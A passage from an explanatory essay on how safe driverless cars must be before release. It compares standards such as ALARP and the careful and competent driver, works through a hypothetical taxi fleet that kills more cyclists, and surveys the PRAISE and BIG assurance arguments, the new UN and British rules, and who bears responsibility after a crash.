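People outside the car also have to predict what it will do. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents while its software was driving, excluding the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. Rear-end collisions also show the smallest reduction in Waymo's injury figures. Drivers may be surprised when an autonomous car brakes or waits where a person would have continued, but Uber's counts can't establish this without a comparable figure for human drivers.

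Pedestrians can't make eye contact with an absent driver, so they have to judge what a car will do from how it moves. Some may hesitate, while others may step out because they expect it to stop. The NTSB could not determine whether the woman in Tempe failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake.

Researchers can study such expectations by measuring the shortest gap in traffic that pedestrians will cross in. Suppose pedestrians accept a gap of five seconds in front of an ordinary car but three in front of a driverless one. At 20 metres per second, the driverless car has 60 metres to stop in instead of 100, and it needs 67 to stop comfortably. A developer who assumed the longer gap would underestimate how often the car must brake hard, and therefore how likely it is to be hit from behind.

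## How is "safe enough" decided, and by whom?

Engineers can estimate how many cyclists a fleet of driverless cars will kill, but the estimate doesn't determine how many deaths are acceptable. Regulators, manufacturers and campaigners favour different standards, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same fleet.

### Five possible standards

The usual standard in British industry is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A developer must therefore take a precaution even if it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. ALARP gives developers a reason to keep looking for improvements, but it sets no maximum risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets that limit, generally at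 a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public.

A simpler standard is that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, which the car industry calls a "positive risk balance". Anyone with enough crash data can check whether they meet it. But the law firm BLM told the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart, during their joint review of automated vehicle law, that most casualties involve a small minority of drivers, often bad ones. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver and still drive worse than most people.

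An overall figure can also hide situations in which the cars are less safe than human drivers. A regulator could instead require the cars to be no worse than human drivers in any class of situation, such as overtaking a cyclist or turning in the dark. Someone must then choose the classes, and the more there are, the more likely a car is to fail one by chance. Suppose a car is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 20 classes, and the regulator tests each class separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The car has a 64% chance of appearing worse in at least one.

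The British government prefers to compare automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers, who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Its consultation on ten draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes such driving in terms of behaviour, including anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British draft contains no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to provide statistically significant evidence. The government expects cars that behave carefully to make the roads safer as well. This is plausible, but a car with a rare fault could pass every behavioural test and still kill more people than a careful driver would.

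A proposed UN regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, would require manufacturers to show that their systems are free from "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 uses the same phrase and defines it as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral ideas. This definition makes the threshold a moral one but doesn't specify what it is. The UN text therefore adds a competent and careful driver as a general benchmark.

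### A fleet that saves lives but kills more cyclists

The table is for a hypothetical national fleet of one million driverless taxis, each covering 20,000 miles a year. It compares the deaths they would cause with those that human drivers would cause over the same distance.

| People killed per year | Human drivers | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 18 |
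| Cyclists | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

A regulator who looked only at total deaths would approve the fleet because it saves 30 lives a year, but one who required it to be no worse for any group of road users would reject it because seven more cyclists die.

Under ALARP, whether the fleet is safe enough depends on what the developer could do to protect cyclists. Suppose a better sensor would reduce cyclist deaths from 22 to 14 a year. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £16 million a year. At £20 per taxi per year, the sensor would cost £20 million in total, which is more than the benefit but not grossly so, and the developer must fit it. At £400 per taxi, it would cost 25 times the benefit, and the developer could probably refuse. ALARP can therefore permit a fleet that is more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are, if every remedy would cost grossly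 more than its benefit. It can also rule out a fleet that is safer for everyone, if the developer has left out a cheap improvement.

Careful and competent drivers would cause fewer deaths than the average driver. If they would cause 60 over this distance, the taxis fail the comparison even on total deaths. Under the government's behavioural approach, however, the reason for the cyclists' deaths matters more than the number. If the software notices cyclists later than a careful driver would, it fails on hazard perception. But if cyclists die because they take more chances around driverless cars, each taxi might have behaved acceptably.

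People still have to judge whether the risk to cyclists is "unreasonable". The draft British principles say the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" seems to allow some increase, but the draft doesn't say how much.

The size of each group matters too. If 20 million people travel by car and two million cycle, each car traveller's annual risk of death falls by 1.5 in a million on average, while each cyclist's rises by 3.5 in a million. Many people do both, so their lower risk in a car offsets their higher risk on a bicycle, but someone who cycles everywhere faces only the higher risk.

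### What the Law Commissions heard

The two Law Commissions asked in 2020 which of three comparisons with human drivers was most appropriate. In their summary, *Automated Vehicles* (2021), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that none had won a clear majority. The Scottish Law Commission's full analysis gives these figures for the 89 people and organisations that answered:

| Preferred standard | Responses |
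|---|---|
| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 (27%) |
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 (25%) |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault | 5 (6%) |
| None of these | 38 (43%) |

The 38 disagreed among themselves. Transport for London thought all three standards too low, noting that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists suffered 3,147 deaths and serious injuries in London in 2019, compared with 575 for car occupants. Oxbotica, which develops self-driving software, objected that nobody could measure any of the standards accurately. Others wanted a mixture. Five AI, another developer, asked what a regulator should do if a car met one standard and failed another, as the imaginary taxis do.

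Manufacturers, developers and fleet operators supplied 20% of all responses to the consultation, and disability groups 3%, so its results do not measure public opinion as a poll would. In later government workshops, members of the public moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and their support grew once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

Respondents agreed more about who should decide. Of 82 respondents, 59 supported the proposal that a government minister, the Secretary of State, should make the decision on the advice of a specialist regulator. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, argued that how safe is safe enough is a policy question, for which politicians should be accountable. The main trade body for British carmakers wanted the minister's decision to be a "mere formality" after technical approval. Someone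 would still have to make the policy choice by setting the pass mark for the technical tests. Two insurance-industry bodies and the National Physical Laboratory proposed barring the minister from approving a car that the regulator had rejected. That would guard against political pressure to approve a dangerous car, but the minister could still be pressed to block a safe one.

### The case for early release

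A high safety standard may lead to more deaths if it keeps cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compares releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting does not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions the study explores. At best, the two policies result in about the same number of deaths, and at worst, waiting results in more than half a million additional deaths.

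According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, releasing autonomous cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. About 35,200 people were dying on American roads each year at the time, so even if these cars had replaced every human driver overnight, a constant 10% improvement would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. The rest, which is most of the benefit, must come largely from cars improving sooner because they are already in use. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and small trials, the case for early release would be much weaker, although Kalra and Groves think this is implausible.

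The comparison also assumes that we know how safe the cars are. Detecting a 10% improvement in the death rate would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% improvement. With less data, a government that required a 10% improvement could easily approve a car that was actually 10% worse than human drivers.

Kalra compares early driverless cars to new human drivers, who also need time on the road to improve. But a software fault affects every car that runs the same version, not just one car as a novice's bad habit does. Nearly all drivers were novices once, so they tolerate a risk that they once imposed on others. A pedestrian who never takes a driverless taxi has no such exchange with the company that runs it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that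 works to that person's advantage.

Pedestrians and cyclists have not consented to the risk from autonomous cars, and nobody could ask them all. But they have not consented to the risk from drunk drivers either, who will keep killing people while safer cars wait for approval. If every pedestrian had a veto, ordinary driving would be impossible too. Lack of consent is therefore generally a poor reason to prefer delay, but a better reason to require that the cars make pedestrians and cyclists safer too. Waymo's lower injury rates for both groups suggest that a developer can achieve this.

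There are also practical reasons for caution. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warns that if the public is unprepared for deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". The Law Commissions asked about a compromise in which a regulator would first allow a limited number of cars to gather data. Some respondents saw merit in this, while others feared it would put unsafe cars on public roads or add to manufacturers' burdens. A small fleet puts fewer people at risk but also produces evidence slowly.

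### Trolley problems

In the best-known ethical puzzle about driverless cars, the brakes fail and the car must hit either one person or five. The puzzle, which comes from the trolley problem in moral philosophy, shows that people disagree about whether the number of people, their ages or whether they broke the law should affect who is saved. It also shows that the car will do something even if its designer gives it no instruction.

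Trolley problems assume certainty about who will die, which a car's sensors and predictions could rarely provide. Designers distribute risk far more often through ordinary decisions, such as how much room the car leaves when overtaking. Moving 30 centimetres away from a cyclist might reduce the cyclist's risk of death from three in 100 million to one in 100 million, but raise the occupants' risk of death in a collision with oncoming traffic from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. A fleet may make this choice millions of times a day. A car can also avoid the choice by waiting behind the cyclist, an option that trolley problems leave out.

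### The PRAISE argument

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose using safety-case methods to argue about such choices. The top claim of their pattern, PRAISE, is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context, which they define to mean that no affected group could *reasonably* reject the decision to deploy it. A taxi company that objected only to keep out competitors would not be objecting reasonably. The test derives from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles people could justify to others who also seek terms everyone can accept.

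The pattern uses four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system benefits the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it does not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it respects their capacity to live and act for their own reasons.
- Justice: the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy are fairly distributed.

Transparency is a supporting principle, because nobody can judge the other claims without information about the system and the decisions behind it.

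The developer fills in a table, or matrix, for each of the first three principles. The benefits matrix records what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. The risk matrix does the same for harms that remain after safety measures, including loss of work and invasion of privacy. The autonomy matrix covers questions such as whether the system manipulates or misleads people, whether they can stop it, and whether it responds to considerations they would endorse. Porter and colleagues give the example of a passenger alone in a taxi at night who doesn't want it to pick up a drunken stag party. The pattern allows trustworthy regulators to give informed consent for people who cannot give it themselves.

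The justice argument then uses all three matrices. It requires that no group bears only risk, that any group bearing risk for a minimal benefit is compensated, and that nobody's autonomy is unduly constrained. Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deployment would be unacceptable if the developer can't meet these conditions by changing the system, its use or its surroundings. The developer must also check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, for example by offering convenient travel that disabled people cannot use.

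Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the trade-offs that remain. They use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, going back and forth between their reactions to the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts. They adjust the proposal until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise.

### A short case

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary taxi service in a city centre. The table below applies a similar analysis to the fleet that kills more cyclists and condenses the three matrices into one.

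| Group | Main benefits | Main remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper travel, fewer deaths | Crashes, loss of privacy | Little control over the route or fellow passengers |
| Pedestrians | Cleaner air, slightly fewer deaths | Crashes, being filmed | No way to opt out |
| Cyclists | Cleaner air | Seven more deaths a year | No way to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Little say in the decision |
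| Operator | Profit | Financial and legal losses | None |

The rows for taxi drivers and cyclists fail the conditions. Taxi drivers bear risk and get no benefit, so the operator might have to pay for retraining or offer them other jobs. Cyclists face a higher risk of death and get only a minimal benefit, cleaner air.

Suppose the only useful sensor is the one that costs £400 per taxi per year. The panel instead considers a rule requiring taxis to wait behind cyclists on narrow streets. This would also reduce cyclist deaths to 14, but it would add 20 seconds to the average four-mile trip. Over five billion trips a year, passengers would lose about 28 million hours. At £10 an hour, this would cost £278 million, 17 times the £16 million benefit, so ALARP would probably not require the rule.

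PRAISE could lead to a different answer because it is based on what each group could reasonably object to. A passenger who takes 200 trips a year loses just over an hour a year, which is trivial compared with a cyclist's death. But the passengers' objection is much stronger if we compare that hour with the reduction in each cyclist's annual risk of death, which is four in a million. Porter and colleagues do not say which comparison to make, and philosophers who accept Scanlon's approach disagree about it.

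The panel might adopt the rule because it returns cyclists to slightly below their original risk while still giving passengers cheaper and safer travel than before. It could record this reason, the evidence that deaths will fall to 14, and a commitment to reconsider if they don't. Another panel might reject the rule because longer trips could send some passengers back to driving themselves. PRAISE would require both panels to give the cyclists a reason, but it doesn't determine which decision they should reach.

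### The BIG argument

A promise to cyclists is of little use if the engineers who train the detector never hear of it. The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues proposed in 2025, connects the two. The name stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded": balanced between safety and other values, integrated across ethics and engineering, and grounded in established safety practice. It has three levels:

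| Level | Basis | Claim for the taxi fleet (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | PRAISE | The fleet distributes benefits and risks fairly, and cyclists are no worse off |
| System | SACE | Each taxi waits behind cyclists on narrow streets |
| Model | AMLAS, for a component with a specific task | The detector finds cyclists early enough, by day and at dusk |

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, needs a different lowest-level argument, one that covers its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. A developer who adapts the model for a particular task can link this argument to the argument for that task.

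The links work in both directions. If tests show that the detector misses too many cyclists at dusk, the taxi can't reliably wait behind them and the figure of 14 deaths is no longer credible. The panel would then have to reconsider its decision and might limit the service to daylight. Without the links, engineers might treat the same result as only a small loss of accuracy.

Turning a principle into a requirement is still difficult, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist. One of their examples is a robot that helps people dress at home and can control the curtains, heating and lights. Its designers consult specialists and users to turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into precise rules, which software can check for conflicts. For instance, one rule might be to open the curtains when the user asks, to respect autonomy, and another to keep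 them closed while the user is undressed, to protect privacy. When the software finds such a conflict, people must decide which rule has priority.

Sometimes the threshold comes from current practice. In Habli and colleagues' example of a satellite that detects wildfires, the new system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. This gives the engineers a definite target, but it doesn't establish that 52 false alarms a month is acceptable.

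### Does a formal argument improve the judgement?

A written argument makes it harder to overlook who bears the risk. A developer who reported only that the taxis save 30 lives a year might never have to discuss the risk to cyclists. With PRAISE, a cycling group can challenge a particular entry, or the reason given for accepting it, without disputing the entire safety case.

A diagram can make a weak judgement look rigorous. Engineers can measure a braking distance, but the claim that a distribution is fair depends on agreement among the people who discussed it. Porter and colleagues acknowledge having no settled way to measure psychological harm, constraints on autonomy or the importance of many benefits. They warn against using the pattern as a checklist. Some critics also argue that hard moral cases are unique and that people should judge them by analogy with clearer cases, not by applying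 general principles. Porter and colleagues reply that the two approaches can complement each other. A panel could, for example, compare the taxis with a new bus lane that endangered cyclists.

The result also depends on who takes part. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion from serving the most powerful. But a developer who chooses the representatives can still influence the outcome, and a group that nobody thinks of will be left out of the table. It is also unclear whether the table should include, for example, the people who mine minerals for the cars' computers, the workers who label training images, or future generations.

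PRAISE probably improves the judgement if readers treat it as a record of the decision rather than proof that the decision was right. Porter and colleagues sensibly suggest checking whether the pattern uncovers problems that other methods miss and whether it leads to changes that make the distribution fairer. Their taxi service example is hypothetical, so it can't provide that evidence.

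## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

If a panel concludes that taxis should wait behind cyclists, its conclusion binds nobody until a law, a licence or a contract gives it force. For road vehicles, much of that law is new. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the entire driving task within an operating domain. The rules apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, which includes cars whose drivers may look away on a motorway and taxis with no driver, but not systems that a driver must supervise all the time.

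### The UN rules

The rules mostly set goals. For example, the draft required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley. The draft set no maximum crash rate and prescribed no technology. In *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a record from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, one of the drafting group's chairs explains that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's management and monitoring in use.

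The safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and describe its operating domain, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. For the car at the roundabout, the SACE documents would supply much of this.

The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for keeping its products safe throughout their life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, so it would have failed such an audit even if its software had driven well. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) point out in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers.

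Evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible and explain their limits, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating domain.

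Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data in a standard format and protect it from tampering. After a crash, these records should help investigators establish whether the system or a person was driving, which often determines who is liable. The rules also assume that the software does not learn while the vehicle is in use, so the vehicle on the road should behave like the one the manufacturer assessed.

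This approach suits a technology that nobody could regulate with a complete list of tests, but it demands more of the authorities, because judging whether an argument about cyclists at dusk is sound is harder than checking a stopping distance. The text also needs work. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that identifies some requirements that no provision assesses and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. In another paper, Japan asks how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a system has no separate detector whose requirements engineers could check, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Governments plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

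### Two instruments and several dates

The same requirements appear in two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose 62 parties include the EU, Japan and Britain. These parties use type approval, in which an authority must approve a kind of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. A British approval could therefore allow a manufacturer to sell a vehicle in Germany but not in the United States.

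Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from adoption, whereas an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The best evidence for Regulation No. 185 is the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July. The regulation is considered adopted and enters into force six months after the notice, unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of 62) object before then. That points to the end of January 2027.

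The shorter period probably refers to the Global Technical Regulation, which Sandhu and colleagues expected to take effect about a month after formal notification. That date matters little in practice, because the regulation is enforceable only in countries that have written it into their own law. Governments have some choice even under the 1958 agreement, whose regulations Sandhu and colleagues describe as binding. The UN notice allows a government to declare that it disagrees with a regulation or does not intend to apply it from the starting date.

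### The competent and careful driver

Both instruments require an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The draft guidance treats this driver as a general benchmark that doesn't depend on any technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they had defined the driver and allowed for national differences. They could model a reference driver, describe careful behaviour, or combine the two, and authorities would not presume that either approach was better.

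The choice can change the result. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver for judging whether a collision on a motorway was avoidable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. If we apply these figures to a city street, the driver needs about 55 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The driver would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 40 metres ahead, so a manufacturer could argue that its car need not avoid the collision either.

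But a careful driver who saw children on the pavement would already have slowed down. From 10 metres per second, the same driver stops in 21 metres. A manufacturer could therefore use a reference model that includes only reflexes to excuse a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. Letting the manufacturer choose the model is safe only if the authority asks what the modelled driver would have done before the emergency.

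Governments might not adopt the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January, the first applicants will have to work from a draft of the guidance.

### Britain

In Britain, UN approval will be only part of the process. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, expects the international rules to shape the technical requirements, while the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds national authorisation, licensing and supervision. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected start of the full system.

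The Act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if, for example, it drew passengers from trains and put more cars on the road. The principles take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

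The consultation on the ten draft principles closed in September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Without these, companies could submit very different evidence for the same principle. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government also decided that explainability did not need its own principle. Unless another rule requires explainability, a company could gain authorisation without being able to explain why its car made a particular decision.

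An earlier proposal from HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering firm, would have had the manufacturer submit a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submit another for its deployment. English health software standards divide the work in a similar way. This division makes sense because a manufacturer can test a shuttle's brakes, but the operator knows which route it will take and who will clean its sensors.

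### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation specifically governs the safety of an automated driving system. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so it is hard to turn a safety case into one. Sidley therefore considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the UN text into its regulations, although American officials supported the text.

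The US government relies more on intervening after a vehicle is on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the new version may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. Comments are open until July 2027. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. The bill, which is pending in Congress, would clarify and expand NHTSA's powers and replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

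Self-certification lets companies put new systems on the road quickly, but the public may learn of a weak safety argument only after crashes. Type approval brings in an outside reviewer earlier, but it can delay a system that would have saved lives, and its value depends on the reviewer's skill. China has chosen a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

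### The European Union

The EU had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN vote. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover safety management, traffic scenarios, validation of simulations and reporting from vehicles in use, so manufacturers in the EU will recognise much of the new UN regulation.

The warehouse robot comes under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. In December 2026, the British company Oxa, formerly Oxbotica, was reported to have obtained the first certification of a machine whose safety functions use AI. This precedent is important because some engineers had doubted that any assessor would accept a learned component in a safety function. But a certificate covers a particular machine and use, and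 other manufacturers can learn from it only as far as they can see the argument behind it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes many driving components as high-risk under the Act. But the Act affects type-approved cars indirectly, by obliging the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.

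### Technical standards

Standards help manufacturers produce the evidence that these laws require. Under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, engineers set safety goals, grade them by risk and trace each requirement to a test. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from foreseeable misuse.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case should address without prescribing a design or a pass mark. A newer specification, ISO/TS 5083, covers automated driving as a whole, including the period after release, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). Standards are usually voluntary, but after a crash, a company that ignored a well-known one will probably have to explain why.

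### Secret safety data

The Dutch vehicle authority has approved Tesla's driver-assistance system, but the safety data behind the approval are secret, which has caused a dispute. The new UN rules on automated driving do not apply to the system because a driver must supervise it. Under a separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". Drivers therefore answer for the system's mistakes but cannot find out how often or where it makes them.

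A company can have good reasons to keep detailed test results secret, since they could help competitors copy its design or help attackers find weaknesses. Secrecy doesn't show that the evidence is poor, and the Dutch officials may have examined it thoroughly, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. Unless the data are published, people cannot judge the argument for themselves and can judge only the authority's competence and independence. When other countries accept an approval, their citizens depend on an authority they did not elect, without being able to read its evidence.

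Summary figures are a poor substitute for the underlying data. Suppose a company announces that cars using its system crash a fifth as often per mile as other cars. To judge that claim, readers would need to know whether the miles were mostly on motorways, what counted as a crash, and how many crashes the human driver prevented. The independent check of Waymo's record was possible only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

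Authorities could publish the main claims, the structure of the argument, the test conditions, the failures and the mileage, while keeping source code and raw video confidential. Independent experts could inspect the rest under a non-disclosure agreement. The UN reporting rules alone will not make this information public, because the reports go to an authority rather than to the public.

### Four kinds of responsibility

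Suppose a driverless taxi in Britain hits a cyclist at dusk. Tests had shown that its detector missed too many cyclists in poor light, but a manager extended the service past sunset anyway. The question "Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the collision, which includes both the detector's error and the manager's decision. Role responsibility concerns the duties that come with a job or position, such as an engineer's duty to report test failures. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which normally depends on what people knew and could control. Legal responsibility concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty.

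The people who contribute to harm, the people to blame for it and the people who must pay for it can be different. The cyclist's dark jacket may have contributed to the collision without making the cyclist blameworthy. The engineers who built the detector also contributed, but they did their duty if they reported its limits clearly. The taxi's insurer may have to pay even though it did nothing wrong and had no part in the crash.

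The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold morally responsible for what it does. We usually blame people for a machine's actions only if they could predict its behaviour and had enough control over it. The maker and the operator of a learning machine may both fail to meet these conditions.

The taxi case has no such gap, because the manager knew that collisions of this kind had become more likely, even though the manager could not have predicted this one. The gap is more plausible if the detector fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, the company chose to release a system that it knew might have undiscovered faults. Whether it deserves blame depends on how hard it looked for them, which a safety case should record.

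Burton and colleagues distinguish this moral problem from a *liability* gap, in which the victim cannot obtain compensation. Lawmakers can close the liability gap by requiring someone to pay regardless of fault, without settling the moral question. Compensation helps an injured cyclist, but it may not satisfy a bereaved family that wants somebody to explain and apologise.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

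Sometimes the blame for harm falls on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. After the Tempe crash, for example, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. An operator in this position may still have done something wrong, but Elish worries that one person's error can hide the decisions that made it likely and dangerous.

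Clinicians may also absorb the legal consequences of an AI system's errors, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor may have to explain why they followed a sepsis adviser's bad recommendation instead of using their own judgement, or why they ignored a good one. The rule that clinicians keep the final decision looks like a safety measure, but it also makes patients likely to blame the clinician. Yet the doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward missed some errors that were meant to be extreme.

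In the NHS, the hospital normally pays the damages because it employs the doctor, so doctors rarely pay anything themselves. They can still face a complaint, an investigation and the loss of their licence. The hospital may find it difficult to recover money from the developer. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product. A hospital could negotiate a contract in advance that makes the developer share the cost of harm from bad recommendations.

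### Mapping who is responsible for what

Researchers at York have developed a way to examine these questions before an accident. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the formula "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". Users specify the actor, the occurrence (a decision, omission or outcome) and the kind of responsibility, then draw the connections as a network. The paper's example is a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. *What's My Role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to the Tempe crash and to software that predicts diabetes complications.

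A simplified map of the taxi collision might look like this:

| Actor | Role | Causal contribution | Moral blame | Possible legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test engineers | Report the detector's limits | Helped develop the detector | None, if they reported clearly | None |
| Manager | Keep the service within safe conditions | Extended the service to dusk | Most of it | Prosecution only for a personal offence |
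| Authorised company | Ensure that the taxis drive safely | Let the manager overrule the tests | Some | Fine or loss of authorisation |
| Fleet operator | Maintain the taxis and respond to incidents | None | None | None |
| Insurer | Compensate victims | None | None | Pays the cyclist |

The map is most useful while the company can still make changes. It might show that nobody has the job of checking that the service runs only in daylight, or that the engineers must report a problem but have no power to stop the service. It could also show that a role is impossible, such as that of an operator who must notice an error and brake within half a second.

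Mapping roles doesn't settle who deserves blame, since people could accept every role in the table and still disagree about how to divide blame between the manager and the company. A company could also misuse the method by assigning every difficult duty to its most junior staff, setting them up as a moral crumple zone before any accident happens. Reviewers should therefore ask whether each person has the time, information and authority that their role requires.

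### Who answers under British law?

The Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or software developer. A person who could take control while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors generally cannot charge them with offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and regains the driver's responsibilities if they ignore a proper demand to take over.

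Some cars will need no user-in-charge. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that a licensed operator must keep these cars roadworthy and respond to breakdowns. If a car keeps breaking traffic rules, the government can fine the authorised company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated car must compensate the victims of an accident that the car causes while driving itself. An injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that an engineer was negligent, although compensation may be lower if the cyclist was partly at fault. The insurer usually pays first and can then try to recover the money from the company that answers to the government for how the car drives.

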